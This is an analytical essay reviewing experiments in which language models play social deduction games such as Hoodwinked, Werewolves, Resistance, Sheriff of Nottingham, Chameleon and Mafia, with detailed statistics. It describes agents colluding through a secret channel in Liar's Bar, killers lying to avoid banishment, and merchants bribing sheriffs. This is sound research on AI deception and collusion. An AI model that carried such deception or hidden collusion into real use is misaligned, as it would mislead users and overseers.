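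The excluded players did fall much further behind, which matters because the highest total wins. Only the paper's other game, Cleanup, in which agents gather apples and can freeze one another, showed clear losses. The excluded players' average score there fell from 5.5 to 0.3 after their opponents got a secret channel, but that drop depended on an extra instruction about automatic success that came with the tool in Cleanup.

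### Why one promise is enough

Zeng and Rudzicz write that the colluders won almost every bluff. The pact can guarantee this only for bluffs that the partner has to judge. When Mike lies and Luke comes next, the bluff succeeds if Luke stays silent, because Lily and Quinn cannot challenge even if they are certain that Mike is lying. Before the channel was added, Luke would have caught nearly all of these bluffs. When Luke lies and Lily comes next, she is not part of the pact and still challenges him about half the time.

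The same promise would protect a bluff much less in Coup, where any player can challenge any claim. Suppose each of Ana's five opponents independently has a 10% chance of challenging a given bluff. The bluff survives 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the time. If Ben promises to stay quiet and does, it survives 0.9⁴, or 66%, of the time. In Liar's Bar, a promise from the one player who can challenge raises survival to 100%, as long as that player keeps it.

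Luke had little reason to break his promise not to challenge Mike, even though the promise was not binding and the partners had to compete with each other. Mike's claims were false only about half the time, below the 59% at which a challenge becomes worthwhile, so Luke scored more by keeping quiet than he would have by challenging everything. A scoring rule that gave no points for letting honest claims pass would have been a harder test of the alliance.

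The pact works by removing a challenge, so it might have protected Mike's next bluff just as well if Luke had announced it to the whole table. But then Lily and Quinn would have known that Luke's acceptance of a claim was no evidence that the claim was true, and they could have challenged the pair more often when the turn order allowed it. Secrecy gives the mafia a similar advantage when its members confer at night, although they still have to win a public vote. Zeng and Rudzicz tested no condition in which all four players could talk openly, so their results can't separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of talking.

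Lily and Quinn became less suspicious, challenging 65% of claims before the channel opened and 53% after. They had no messages to mislead them, but the pact may have changed what they could see. Unchallenged cards stay face down, so each time Luke let a bluff pass, Mike's record showed one fewer exposed lie. The prompt for each challenge decision includes information about the other player's performance so far, so a private agreement between two players could make a liar look more honest even to players outside the agreement.

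## Hoodwinked: discussion before a vote, with and without witnesses

The private channel in Liar's Bar protected liars by silencing the one player who could challenge them. In the hidden-role game Hoodwinked, all the players hear the same discussion and then vote. O'Gara (2023) had language models play the game with and without discussion, and they caught the killer more often when they could talk. Discussion seems to have improved the votes of players who hadn't seen the murder but, with one model, worsened the votes of those who had.

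Hoodwinked was an early test, on OpenAI models that newer ones replaced long ago, and later experiments have tighter controls. *SocialGym* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026), for instance, replays the same deals without discussion, and in one game also lets each model reason privately instead of speaking. Hoodwinked is still useful because it separates the voters by what they knew before anyone spoke.

### A murder, a round of statements and a vote

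The players start locked in a house with four rooms. One is a killer who looks like everyone else, and the innocent players, three in the sample games, search for a key that lets them escape. The killer can murder anyone in the same room, but any other player there becomes an eyewitness and gets a message naming the killer.

After each murder, the survivors take turns making one short statement each, then vote simultaneously. A player who gets more votes than anyone else is banished. The innocents win by banishing the killer or escaping. In *Communication Shapes Collective Inference in Self-Adapting LLM Societies*, Huang and Xiao (2026) later found that speaking in turn helped the majority in Mafia less than speaking all at once.

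The killer's instructions include the line "Tonight, deception is your friend", so we can't tell from the game whether a model would lie without encouragement. O'Gara doesn't report a deception rate. The evidence of deception comes from the transcripts and how the other players voted.

In one sample game, Bob kills Tim in the kitchen. Sally says she saw him do it. Bob answers that he was in the hallway the whole time and that Sally is shifting the blame. Lena saw nothing, decides the killer must be Bob or Sally, and votes for Sally. Bob also votes for Sally, so she leaves the game, and he then kills Lena and wins. (Bob's prompt listed only Tim in the kitchen when he chose to kill, so Sally either walked in during that turn or was guessing.) In another sample game, the third player hears a similar accusation and denial and sides with the accuser.

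Lena should have given Bob's denial almost no weight, because he would deny the murder whether or not he did it. Whether she should have believed Sally depends on how often killers pretend to be eyewitnesses. On average, about one murder in five had an eyewitness. Suppose there is never more than one, and that it is equally likely to be either surviving innocent. If Bob is the killer and Lena saw nothing, the chance that Sally saw the murder is 10/90, or about 11%. So after hearing Sally's story, Lena should think Bob is more likely than Sally to be the killer only if killers invent such a story less than 11% of the time. O'Gara doesn't count invented sightings, but the killers in the quoted exchanges deny the murder and complain of being framed, and they don't claim to have seen someone else do it. If that is typical, Lena should have believed Sally.

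### How often the players caught the killer

O'Gara ran 100 games with discussion and 100 without for each of two models, using the same model for every player. With GPT-3 Curie, a small model, the players banished the killer in 55% of games with discussion and 33% without. With GPT-3.5, the figures were 43% and 32%.

Results in the silent games were close to what would be expected if players who hadn't seen the murder voted at random. With four players, three survive the first murder. The killer votes for an innocent, so the killer is voted out only if both innocents vote correctly. If each picks at random between the other two players, this happens 25% of the time, and if one of them is an eyewitness, it happens 50% of the time. With an eyewitness to one murder in five, the average is 30%. This estimate ignores later votes and games in which someone escapes first, but it suggests that silent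 players detected little beyond what they had seen.

For two shares p₁ and p₂, each from n games, the 95% interval extends on either side of the difference by

1.96 × √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n].

The gain for Curie is 22 points, with an interval of about 9 to 35. The gain for GPT-3.5 is 11 points, with an interval of about −2 to 24, so it could be due to chance.

However, the two results support each other. Across both sets of games, players banished the killer in 98 of 200 games with discussion and 65 of 200 without, a difference of 16.5 percentage points with an interval of about 7 to 26. It is much less clear that discussion helped Curie more than GPT-3.5, since the interval for the 11-point gap between their gains runs from −8 to 30.

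### The same discussion informs and misleads

O'Gara reasons that discussion can't help an eyewitness, who already knows who the killer is, but could mislead them. A player who saw nothing may learn something from the others. Comparing the two groups' vote accuracy should therefore show both what players learn from discussion and how much harm the killer's lies do.

Non-witnesses did better with discussion under both models. The paper's introduction gives their gain as 22 percentage points but doesn't specify the model. Curie's eyewitnesses fell from 82% correct without discussion to 70% with it, while GPT-3.5's were always correct with or without discussion. The introduction presents the 12-point fall as a finding about eyewitnesses in general, but it comes from Curie alone.

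The overall effect depends on how many of the voters are eyewitnesses. If w is their share of the innocent votes, the average change in accuracy is

(1 − w) × 22 − w × 12 points.

With one eyewitness to every fifth murder and two innocents voting each time, w is 10% and accuracy rises by about 19 points. The harm would outweigh the benefit only if w were above 65%. These numbers are rough, because the non-witnesses' gain would change if more of the others had seen the murder. Even so, a lie can badly mislead the players who saw the murder while the group as a whole still votes more accurately.

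Eyewitness testimony can't easily explain the whole gain among non-witnesses. In 100 murders with 20 eyewitnesses, non-witnesses cast 180 votes, only 20 of them after a discussion that included an eyewitness. If testimony turned all 20 from coin tosses into correct votes, accuracy would rise by about 6 points. With twice as many eyewitnesses, it would rise by about 13 points.

Some of the rest may come from players comparing where they last saw each other, and some may have little to do with detecting lies. In the comments under the post announcing *Hoodwinked*, O'Gara explains that players could vote to banish themselves, and that smaller models did so more often. An innocent player who votes for itself is always wrong, so discussion could raise accuracy merely by drawing attention to the other players.

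The 12-point fall among Curie's eyewitnesses is weaker evidence than the gain in banishments because it is based on far fewer votes. O'Gara doesn't give the number in the text, but it could be counted from the public game data on GitHub. The reported percentages could come from as few as 9 out of 11 votes and 7 out of 10. Across all the pairings of models, killers committed about 1.4 murders per game, and about 20% of those murders had an eyewitness. If Curie's games were similar, 100 of them would contain about 28 murders with an eyewitness. With 28 eyewitness votes in each condition, the confidence interval for the change would run from a fall of 34 points to a rise of 10. The interval would exclude zero only with about 95 or more votes in each condition.

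The same caution applies to GPT-3.5's perfect record. If its eyewitnesses voted wrongly 10% of the time on average, they would still get all 28 votes right about one time in 20.

Even if the fall in Curie's accuracy is real, it doesn't necessarily mean that the killer persuaded anyone. Curie's eyewitnesses were wrong 18% of the time even without discussion, with the killer's name in their prompt, so they were already unreliable at using what the prompt told them. Discussion put more text between that name and the vote. The program also cut the earliest turns when a prompt grew too long for a GPT-3 model, and those turns might sometimes have included the murder if it happened well before a later vote. Replacing the killer's statement with irrelevant text of the same length would show how much of the fall was due to the lie.

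### Do stronger models deceive better?

O'Gara also had different models play against each other, with one model as the killer and another as all the innocents. The table gives the share of games in which the players banished the killer. The order of the models follows their scores on academic tests, from weakest to strongest, and the averages are simple means of the published figures. Each figure comes from 50 or 100 games, so it could be off by 10 to 14 points either way. (For Curie against itself, the published table has 56% where the text has 55%.)

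| Killer | Ada as innocents | Curie as innocents | GPT-3.5 as innocents | GPT-4 as innocents | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Ada | 32% | 40% | 72% | 66% | 53% |
| GPT-3 Curie | 48% | 56% | 68% | 72% | 61% |
| GPT-3.5 | 14% | 12% | 43% | 46% | 29% |
| GPT-4 | 25% | 28% | 43% | 26% | 31% |
| Average | 30% | 34% | 57% | 53% | |

Comparing the four killer models in pairs, against each of the four models playing the innocents, gives 24 comparisons. The more advanced killer did better in 18 of them, but 16 of those were comparisons of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 with one of the two GPT-3 models, Ada and Curie. In the other eight comparisons, between Ada and Curie or between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the more advanced killer won two, tied one and lost five. Curie was a worse killer than Ada against three of the four opponents, and O'Gara notes that GPT-3.5 outperformed GPT-4 on most measures.

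The table therefore shows one large step between two groups of models, not a steady improvement with ability. OpenAI had also trained the newer two for conversation, which may matter as much in this game as general ability. The newer models also did better as innocents, catching the killer in more than half of their games, while Ada and Curie did so in about a third.

*AI Deception* (2023), a survey, reports that models like GPT-4 "typically outperformed smaller models" in Hoodwinked. This is true in comparison with the GPT-3 models, but GPT-3.5 is an exception. The survey also reports that larger models committed more murders. The difference was 1.40 murders per game against 1.38.

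O'Gara argues that the more advanced killers owed their success to talking, since they acted much like the others. They killed in front of an eyewitness in 20% of murders, compared with 21% for the others. But non-witnesses were less likely to vote for the more advanced killer in 19 of the 24 comparisons (79%), while eyewitnesses were less likely to do so in only 55%. The advantage therefore appeared mainly among players who had to rely on what others told them.

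The killers' actions did differ in one way that could affect banishments. In most comparisons, the more advanced killers waited longer before their first murder and let more innocents escape. If one of three innocents escapes before the first murder, only the killer and one innocent are left to vote after it. They vote for each other, and the tie saves the killer even though nobody was deceived. Such ties can't explain the non-witnesses' votes, because an innocent left alone with the killer should have no trouble naming the killer. Better lying is still the more likely explanation for those votes.

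Silent games between different models would have tested this more directly. If the newer killers lost their advantage when nobody could speak, that advantage would have to come from the discussion. O'Gara reports silent games only for Curie and GPT-3.5, each playing against itself, and their rates were almost the same, at 33% and 32%.

Results from newer models don't settle the question. When Huang and Xiao had the stronger Claude Sonnet 5 play the mafia against a town of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents, the town's win rate fell by 22 points, but with only 30 games, the interval runs from 2 to 42 points. In The Resistance, where hidden spies try to sabotage a team's missions, He and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini was the best of ten models at playing against the spies but only average as a spy.

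## Werewolves, Resistance and Sheriff: removing or ignoring the talk

In Hoodwinked, discussion seems to have helped mainly the players who hadn't seen the murder. He and colleagues found much the same in a better-controlled experiment with Werewolves. The werewolves won 56% of games with discussion and 73% without it, largely because without discussion the one villager who had found something out couldn't tell the others. Discussion helped honest players less in some of the other games. In Sheriff of Nottingham, a bribe was a strong sign that a merchant was smuggling, but on average the sheriffs ignored it. In Chameleon, honest players explained their suspicions so fully that they revealed the secret the hidden player needed.

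### Playing the same deals in silence

The experiment uses SocialGym, a collection of 22 games that ranges from the Prisoner's Dilemma to Coup and includes six hidden-role games. Each game's rules determine the winner, so no language model has to grade the play. Ten models played every role in every game. Three were from OpenAI (GPT-5-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini), and seven were open models from the Gemma and Qwen families with 1.7 billion to 32 billion parameters.

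In a hidden-role game, one model fills every seat on one side and a second model fills every seat on the other. Ten models make 45 pairs, and each pair plays six deals, for a total of 270 deals per game. Each model in a pair takes the minority side in three of the six deals.

He and colleagues picked four games that still work without talk: Werewolves, Resistance, and two games of alliances called Survivor and Dead Last. They ran every deal twice, once with discussion and once without, keeping the same models in the same seats and roles. They also removed discussion from the rules text for the silent version, so the rules didn't describe a conversation that wouldn't happen. The rules for voting, proposals and winning stayed the same. Imran doesn't mention any such matching in Coup.

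Matching the deals doesn't remove all the luck, because a model can make different choices in the same position. Two plays of the same Survivor deal, both with discussion, had different winners 73% of the time. Averages over many deals are much more reliable than any single pair of games.

### What the villagers lose in Werewolves

SocialGym's version of Werewolves has two werewolves and four villagers. One villager is the Seer, who inspects a player each night as the detective does in Mafia, and another is the Witch, who can save one victim and poison one player. During the day, every living player speaks once, and then they all vote at the same time. Nobody learns the role of a player who dies, so the villagers can't easily tell whether they voted out a werewolf.

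The werewolves' win rate rose by 17 points when nobody could talk. The 95% interval is about 9 to 25 points if we treat the two sets of 270 games as independent, but it is probably somewhat narrower because the deals were matched.

The villagers' loss came from the votes of villagers other than the Seer. In the silent games, the Seer still voted for a werewolf 60% of the time, but the other villagers' rate fell from 53% to 40%, about the same as voting at random (41%). On the first day of a silent game, an ordinary villager knows only who died and has nothing to compare that with. The Seer can't share its discovery, so the discovery affects only one vote out of four, when discussion could have let it affect all of them.

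To estimate the value of that discovery, suppose the Witch saves the first victim, so the Seer votes among five other players, two of them werewolves. The inspection finds a werewolf 40% of the time. If it clears a villager, the Seer can choose among the remaining four players, half of whom are werewolves. A Seer who uses the inspection properly is therefore right 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 70% of the time on the first day, without any other evidence. The actual figure of 60%, which covers all days, suggests that some of the models failed to use what they had learned.

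If the other villagers had copied the Seer's vote, they would also have been right about 60% of the time. With discussion, their accuracy rose from 40% to 53%, about two-thirds of the way to that level. Some of the gain may have come from other sources, such as the Witch or a werewolf's clumsy defense, and the Seer isn't alive for every vote. The werewolves could also lie during the discussion, so the 13-point gain is net of any harm from their lies. There is no sign that the werewolves talked the Seer out of a correct vote, as may have happened to Curie's eyewitnesses in Hoodwinked.

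Removing discussion hurt GPT-5-mini's villagers far more than the average villager team. They won 96% of games with discussion and 30% without. Each model played the villagers in only 27 deals, so these figures represent 26 wins and 8, but chance can't plausibly explain a difference that large. All the villager teams together won 44% of games with discussion and 27% without. GPT-5-mini's lead over the average therefore shrank from 52 percentage points to 3, so nearly all of its advantage as a villager depended on the conversation.

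The ratings of the ten models show a similar pattern. He and colleagues use Elo ratings, in which a lead of d points corresponds to an expected win rate of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

In Werewolves, the gap between the best and the worst model was 725 points with discussion and 232 without. By this formula, the best model should beat the worst 98% of the time when they can talk and 79% of the time when they can't. The order of the models hardly changed.

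GPT-5-mini's 96% also depends on its opponents, most of which were much weaker. When it played both sides with discussion, its villagers won 63% of games. He and colleagues report no version of those games without discussion, so it is unclear how much discussion helps villagers whose opponents are equally good at it.

A later experiment gives some idea of how much depends on the Seer speaking up. In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to imitate winning players, then trained it further on three SocialGym games with a reward that depended almost entirely on whether its side won. Over this second stage, the share of Seer speeches that announced an inspection rose from 35% to 63%. Afterward, all the villagers voted for the same werewolf on the first day in 37 of 60 games,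 up from 15, and they won 36 of those 37.

The agreement could be rather mindless. In one game, the Seer, Michelle, said she had inspected Donald and found him innocent. She also said it was suspicious that two players were pushing the others to target Shirley. The other three villagers repeated this suspicion word for word, including Shirley, who referred to herself by name. All four then voted out a werewolf.

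### Thinking without speaking

The drop in the silent games could instead have happened because the villagers reasoned less before voting. Language models often do better when they write out some reasoning before they answer, and a speech before a vote lets them do that, whether or not anyone reads it. Deleting the discussion removes this opportunity to reason as well as the information. If the villagers voted badly for this reason, the Seer's missing report would matter less than it seems.

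To check whether the lost thinking had caused the drop, He and colleagues ran the Werewolves deals a third time, replacing each player's speech with a private reasoning turn. If it had, the werewolves' win rate should have returned to about 56%. It was 69%, much closer to the 73% of the silent games.

Private reasoning thus recovered about 4 of the 17 points, and with 270 games in each condition, that gain could be due to chance (the interval runs from about −4 to 12). The remaining 13 points, between private reasoning and open discussion, are much harder to put down to chance (about 5 to 21). This suggests that writing helped the villagers mainly when the other players could read it.

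GPT-5-mini's villagers won 6 of 27 games (22%) with private reasoning, no improvement on the 8 they won in silence. This model is a weaker test of the thinking explanation because it reasons before every answer anyway. The control is more informative for models such as the Qwen3 family, which ran with their thinking mode switched off.

The control doesn't separate the facts villagers learn from discussion, such as the result of an inspection, from the chance it gives them to agree on a target. Agreement matters because the villagers can vote out a werewolf only if it gets more votes than anyone else, so those who suspect different werewolves can waste their votes. An otherwise silent game in which the program announced the Seer's result to everyone would show how much the facts help by themselves. Removing the Seer but keeping the discussion would show how much agreement helps.

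### Resistance keeps a public record

In Resistance, three loyal players try to complete missions, and two spies, who know each other's roles, try to sabotage them. Before each proposal, every player speaks once. A leader then proposes a team of two or three, and everyone votes on it. If a majority approves, each member of the team secretly plays a success or a fail card, and one fail card makes the mission fail. The players learn how many fail cards there were, but not who played them. The loyal players need three successful missions to win, and the spies need three failed ones.

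Without discussion, the spies' win rate rose from 59% to 70%, a smaller change than in Werewolves. He and colleagues attribute the smaller change to the fact that proposals, votes and mission results all stay public. Suppose Ana is loyal and goes on a two-player mission with Ben, and the mission fails. Even without discussion, Ana now knows that Ben is a spy, and the others know that at least one of the two is.

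Players can combine such results. *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (Rahimirad, Gergerli et al., 2025) gives an example from Avalon, a variant of Resistance. Two of five players are evil. Alice and Bob go on a mission that fails, and then Carol and Dave do the same. Each pair must contain an evil player and there are only two, so Eve, the fifth player, is certainly good. Smaller versions of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 failed to deduce this.

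Rahimirad and colleagues' agent leaves this kind of inference to a separate program, which estimates each player's role from the teams, votes and results. A language model reads the conversation and can only adjust those estimates slightly. In their six-player games, a good side of these agents won 75% of the time on average, about as often as a good side of full DeepSeek-R1 models (71%). *Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games* (2019) describes an earlier Avalon agent that doesn't use natural-language conversation at all. Agents can evidently play Resistance fairly well without relying on what other players say.

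Still, the win rates are weak evidence that silence helps spies in Resistance less than it helps werewolves. The interval for the spies' 11-point gain runs from about 3 to 19. The werewolves gained 6 points more than the spies, but the interval for that difference runs from about −5 to 17, so silence could have the same effect in both games. The stronger evidence is that ordinary villagers in Werewolves fell to chance when nobody could talk.

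The smaller effect in Resistance might also mean that most of the models were bad at the game even with discussion, so playing without it could not make them much worse. When they led the loyal side, several of the open models proposed a team with a spy about 80% of the time, close to the 79% expected from a random draw. GPT-5-mini did so 43% of the time and GPT-4o 46%.

A loyal leader can get below the 79% average for random teams without identifying any spies, just by joining every team it proposes. A random pair contains a spy 70% of the time and a random trio 90%, so the 79% average implies that about 55% of the proposals were for pairs. If the leader takes one place and fills the rest at random, the risk of including a spy falls to 50% for a pair and 83% for a trio, or about 65% overall. Models that stayed near 80% did worse than this, so they were hardly making full use of the public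 record.

### Bribes that the sheriffs didn't read

He and colleagues didn't test Sheriff of Nottingham in silence, because the talk is part of the game. In each of four rounds, one of the four players is the sheriff and the others are merchants, who pack their bags with either honest goods or contraband. A merchant can then make a case for its bag and offer a bribe. The sheriff either inspects the bag or lets it pass, and collects the bribe only by letting the bag pass. The player with the most gold at the end wins.

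A bribe isn't quite cheap talk, since the merchant has to pay it if the sheriff accepts. Across 1,620 bags, 85% of those with a bribe held contraband, compared with 29% of those without. The sheriffs inspected 53% of the bags with a bribe and 55% of the others, so on average they ignored what a bribe revealed about the bag.

The table estimates how much this reduced detection in 100 typical bags. Merchants offered a bribe for about 67% of bags, averaged over the ten models. The table compares the sheriffs' actual inspections with those of a sheriff who inspects the same number of bags but chooses only bribed ones. It assumes that the sheriffs did no better than chance at picking out contraband, both among the bribed bags and among the others.

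| | Bribed bags | Other bags | All bags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of bags | 67 | 33 | 100 |
| Bags with contraband | 57 | 10 | 67 |
| Inspections, as played | 36 | 18 | 54 |
| Contraband found, as played | 30 | 5 | 35 |
| Inspections by a sheriff who reads the bribe | 54 | 0 | 54 |
| Contraband found by that sheriff | 46 | 0 | 46 |

The sheriff who reads the bribe finds 46 bags of contraband instead of 35, and 85% of the inspections succeed instead of about 66%. Since 67% of all bags held contraband, the 66% rate is about what sheriffs would get by choosing bags at random. Inspecting every bribed bag and no others would take 13 more inspections and catch 57 of the 67 smugglers.

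The 29% is lower than it would be if all the merchants behaved alike. Two small models, Gemma3-4B and Qwen3-1.7B, rarely smuggled and rarely offered bribes. GPT-5-mini smuggled in 97% of the bags for which it offered a bribe and in none of the others. These three models packed about 62% of the bags that came without a bribe. Among the other seven models, about 88% of bags with a bribe and 74% of bags without one contained contraband, so a bribe was a much weaker clue to what was inside. A sheriff who doesn't know which model is playing a merchant can still use the overall pattern, but would lose most of the benefit at a table where everyone smuggles.

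The sheriffs' averages also combine models that reacted to bribes in opposite ways. GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o tended to take the bribe and skip the inspection. GPT-5-mini inspected 20% of bribed bags and 36% of the others, and GPT-4o inspected 29% and 69%. Gemma3-4B inspected 64% of bribed bags and 40% of the others.

Accepting a bribe earned the sheriff more on average than inspecting a bag, 3.96 gold compared with 3.16. But a smuggler whose bag passes gains about 5 gold more than the sheriff, even after paying the bribe. The sheriff therefore gains a little on the two uninvolved merchants and loses more to the smuggler. That loss should usually matter to a sheriff who wants to finish first, especially if the smuggler is already a close rival.

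Qwen3-1.7B, the weakest model overall, came first in Sheriff, and Gemma3-4B came second. Qwen3-1.7B inspected 84% of bribed bags and 79% of the others, so it wasn't using bribes to decide what to inspect either. Both models were also unusually honest merchants, which may have helped them as much as any suspicion of bribes, since the other sheriffs inspected more than half of all bags.

The game theory paper *Correlation in Extensive-Form Games* (2019) analyzes a two-player version of Sheriff in which the smuggler and the sheriff follow a recommended plan. If the smuggler offers a bribe that the plan doesn't call for, the sheriff concludes that the smuggler has departed from it and inspects the cargo as punishment, which gives the smuggler a reason to follow the plan. The sheriffs in SocialGym had no agreed plan, and offering a bribe didn't make an inspection more likely on average, so the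 merchants had little reason to stop.

### Honest players who give away the secret

Discussion can also help the hidden minority when the majority says too much. In Chameleon, five players see a card with 16 words. Four of them, the Citizens, know which word is secret, and the fifth, the Chameleon, doesn't. Each player gives a one-word clue, then each speaks once, and then all vote. The Chameleon wins if the players accuse a Citizen, and if they accuse the Chameleon, it can still win by naming the secret word.

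*Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?* (2025) describes a dilemma for the Citizens. A Citizen who says the secret word proves its innocence but tells the Chameleon the answer. A clue that gives nothing away protects the word but makes the Citizen look like the Chameleon.

The stronger models, GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o, never gave the secret word as a clue, whereas Qwen3-1.7B did so in every game. But in games where nobody had given the word as a clue, GPT-5-mini's Citizens named it in discussion 68% of the time and GPT-4o's did so 96% of the time. In one game, GPT-5-mini's Citizens hinted at rugby with "scrum", "tackle", "ruck" and "lineout", and one of them then told the other players that these clues all pointed to rugby.

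The Citizens were supposed to use the discussion to explain their suspicions. To explain why a clue is suspicious, a Citizen compares it with the secret word, which is easiest to do by naming the word. The prompt may have made this more likely because it didn't warn the Citizens that the Chameleon reads their messages, though they could have worked that out from the rules, which list the Chameleon among the players in the discussion.

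A Chameleon that the others caught could still win by guessing the word. It guessed correctly 63% of the time when a Citizen had named the word in discussion, and 15% of the time when nobody had. The Citizens therefore won 37% of these games after a leak and 85% without one.

If the leaks caused the whole difference, naming the word in discussion helps the Citizens only if it makes them more than 0.85/0.37, or 2.3, times as likely to catch the Chameleon. That is impossible for a team that would catch the Chameleon more than 44% of the time without naming the word, because its catch rate would have to exceed 100%. The 0.85 and 0.37 come from different games, so a leak may do less harm than this, but it would have to do much less for GPT-4o's habit of naming the word to make sense.

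Training can reduce the leaks. In the later experiment by He, Li and colleagues, Citizens played by Qwen3-4B named the secret word in 90% of their speeches before training and in 28% after the model had learned to imitate winning players, even though Chameleon wasn't among the games it trained on.

### Following a call to vote

Survivor and Dead Last have no hidden roles, so there is no liar to find, but they show how readily models act on what another player tells them. Six players talk, form alliances and vote each other out until three are left. He and colleagues used a language model to identify, among 4,769 speeches, those in which a player called on the others to vote against somebody, then compared these calls with the votes that followed.

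After a player called for a vote against someone, 65% of the other players' votes went to the person named, compared with 24% expected by chance. The callers usually meant what they said, and 83% of the time their own next vote was against the person they had named. GPT-5-mini was the most persuasive model. After its first call against a player, 74% of the others' votes went to that player, who left the game 69% of the time.

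The 65% probably overstates the power of persuasion, because a player may call for a vote against someone the others already wanted to remove. The silent games give a better idea of what talk adds. In Survivor, 78% of ballots named the eliminated player when players could talk, and 62% did when they couldn't. Random voting would have produced 55%, because the eliminated player is by definition the one with the most votes. Talk therefore raised agreement by about 16 points, well short of the 41-point gap between 65% and 24%.

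In Dead Last, the last three players share 100 points only if they all propose exactly the same split. They managed this in 40% of games with discussion and 2% without.

The same readiness to follow that helps villagers when the Seer speaks also helps a deceiver when an accusation is false. In a Chameleon game from the experiment by He, Li and colleagues, the secret word seems to have been something close to wool, and a Citizen named Laura gave the odd clue "south". Another Citizen accused her, and the Chameleon, which had copied its own clue from an earlier player, then repeated the accusation almost word for word. All five players, including Laura, voted for her, and the Chameleon won.

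## Mafia: speaking at once, speaking in turn, or not speaking

Discussion helped the villagers in Werewolves mainly because the Seer could tell them what it had found. In most of the Mafia games that Huang and Xiao ran, the majority (the town) had no Seer or detective. In theory, such a town can do no better than vote out a random player each day. Towns of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents did much better than that when all players wrote their statements at once. Most of their advantage over silent towns disappeared when the players spoke in turn. Over repeated games, the citizens also gave up the habit that had helped them most at the start.

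The experiment covers 7,416 games with 8 to 100 players. Each day, every living player makes a public statement of up to 80 words, and then they all vote at once. The next day, everyone learns which side the eliminated player was on and who voted for whom. Huang and Xiao compared three forms of the game. In broadcast, the players write their statements before reading anyone else's. In turn-taking, they speak in order around a circle, starting from a random seat, and see what the earlier speakers said. In silence, they only vote.

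After each game, the agents saw everyone's role and rewrote their private strategy notes, which the agents in the next game inherited. A society usually went through 60 games, or generations, under one form of discussion. Societies under different forms played with the same role assignments, except for turn-taking with 26 players, so lucky assignments can't explain the differences among the others.

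### What a blind vote achieves

A vote that takes no account of roles hits the mafia with probability m/n, where n players are alive and m of them are mafia. Migdał (2010), in *A mathematical model of the Mafia game*, derived from this the mafia's chance of winning the whole game, w(n, m). A day and a night remove either two citizens or one citizen and one mafia member, so

w(n, m) = (n − m)/n × w(n − 2, m) + m/n × w(n − 2, m − 1).

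The mafia loses when it has no members left and wins once it outnumbers the citizens. With four players, one of them mafia, the first vote eliminates a citizen 3/4 of the time. After the night kill, one citizen and one mafia member remain, and they vote for each other. A coin toss breaks the tie, so the mafia wins 3/4 × 1/2 = 37.5% of games. With three mafia members among 16 players, it wins 57.6% of games.

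Adding a citizen can hurt the town. Going from eight players to nine raises a lone mafia member's chance of winning from 27% to 41%, because the town gets no additional vote and each vote is less likely to eliminate the mafia member. All the groups in the experiment started with an even number of players, so this effect doesn't complicate comparisons between group sizes.

The formula also agrees with the square-root rule that Braverman and colleagues found for an evenly matched game. Yao (2008) objected in *A Theoretical Study of Mafia Games* that their theorem doesn't establish the rule. The objection seems mistaken, because the theorem keeps a fixed ratio between the mafia's size and the square root of the town's size as the town grows, while Yao varies the ratio and the town's size together. In any case, Yao's own bounds on the mafia's chances support the rule.

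The blind vote can be a fair approximation even though real players vote on suspicion. *Cumulative suspicion and absorption dynamics in an agent-based Mafia game* (Stock and da Silva, 2026) simulates towns where players become more likely to be eliminated during the day as suspicion of them builds up. When there were few mafia and no detectives, a formula based on random elimination predicted fairly well how often the town eliminated the whole mafia early on.

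Huang and Xiao measure how far a society's votes depart from m/n. If q is the actual probability that a vote hits the mafia, the tilt θ satisfies

logit(q) = logit(m/n) + θ,

where logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)), the logarithm of the odds. A tilt of θ therefore multiplies the odds of a hit by e^θ. With three mafia among 16 players, a blind vote has odds of 3 to 13, or a 19% chance of a hit. A tilt of 1.36 multiplies the odds by 3.9, which raises the chance to about 47%. A negative tilt means that the town hits the mafia less often than a blind vote would.

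The same tilt helps the town more in a larger group, because the group votes more often before the game ends. Raising the tilt from zero to 0.1 adds about 5 percentage points to the town's win rate with three mafia among 16 players, and about 8 points with seven among 100.

### Broadcast, turn-taking and silence

Huang and Xiao compared the three forms in nine combinations of group size and mafia size, from 8 players with two mafia to 46 players with five. Broadcast produced better votes than silence in all nine, with an advantage in tilt of between 0.35 and 1.05. The table shows the town's win rate in two of the nine, next to the rate that Migdał's formula gives for blind votes.

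| Group | Silence | Blind votes | Broadcast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46 players, 5 mafia | 29% | 44% | 70% |
| 16 players, 5 mafia | 3% | 15% | 26% |

With 46 players, the advantage in tilt was 0.62 (95% interval 0.44 to 0.81), so the odds of hitting the mafia were nearly twice as high in each vote. About 15 of the 41 points between the two win rates come from silent towns doing worse than blind votes, and the other 26 from broadcast towns doing better.

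Turn-taking gave players the same number of statements as broadcast but helped much less. It trailed broadcast by 0.35 to 0.79 in seven of the nine combinations and beat silence in only three. With two mafia among 16 players, it did slightly worse than silence.

Another way to compare the three is by the number of mafia members among 16 players that would give each side an even chance. That number is 2.6 with blind votes, compared with 3.7 for broadcast, 2.4 for silence and 2.2 for turn-taking. Broadcast's advantage over silence was greatest when the mafia was large, because silent towns got worse much faster than towns with broadcast as mafia members were added.

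These comparisons are experimental, so they show the effect of changing the form of discussion. But that effect includes anything the agents learned under each form, because their notes differed too. The first games exclude this learning, since no agent had notes yet. Across 23 matched pairs of first games, tilt was 1.25 higher under broadcast than under silence (interval 0.54 to 2.22).

A technical fault made some agents lose part of their memory of the current game in 549 games, but this is less of a concern. Without those games, broadcast still beats silence in all nine combinations. Turn-taking clearly trails broadcast in six combinations instead of seven, and it no longer clearly trails silence when two of the 16 players are mafia.

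### Why silent towns do worse than chance

Mafia members know one another, and they can use that knowledge even in a silent vote. Wang (2024), in *Optimal Strategy in Werewolf Game*, points out that if everybody votes individually, the mafia can spare their partners and vote together against a citizen. Suppose there are five mafia among 16 players and the 11 citizens vote at random. Each player then receives, on average, less than one vote from the citizens, so five mafia votes for the same citizen will nearly always decide who is eliminated.

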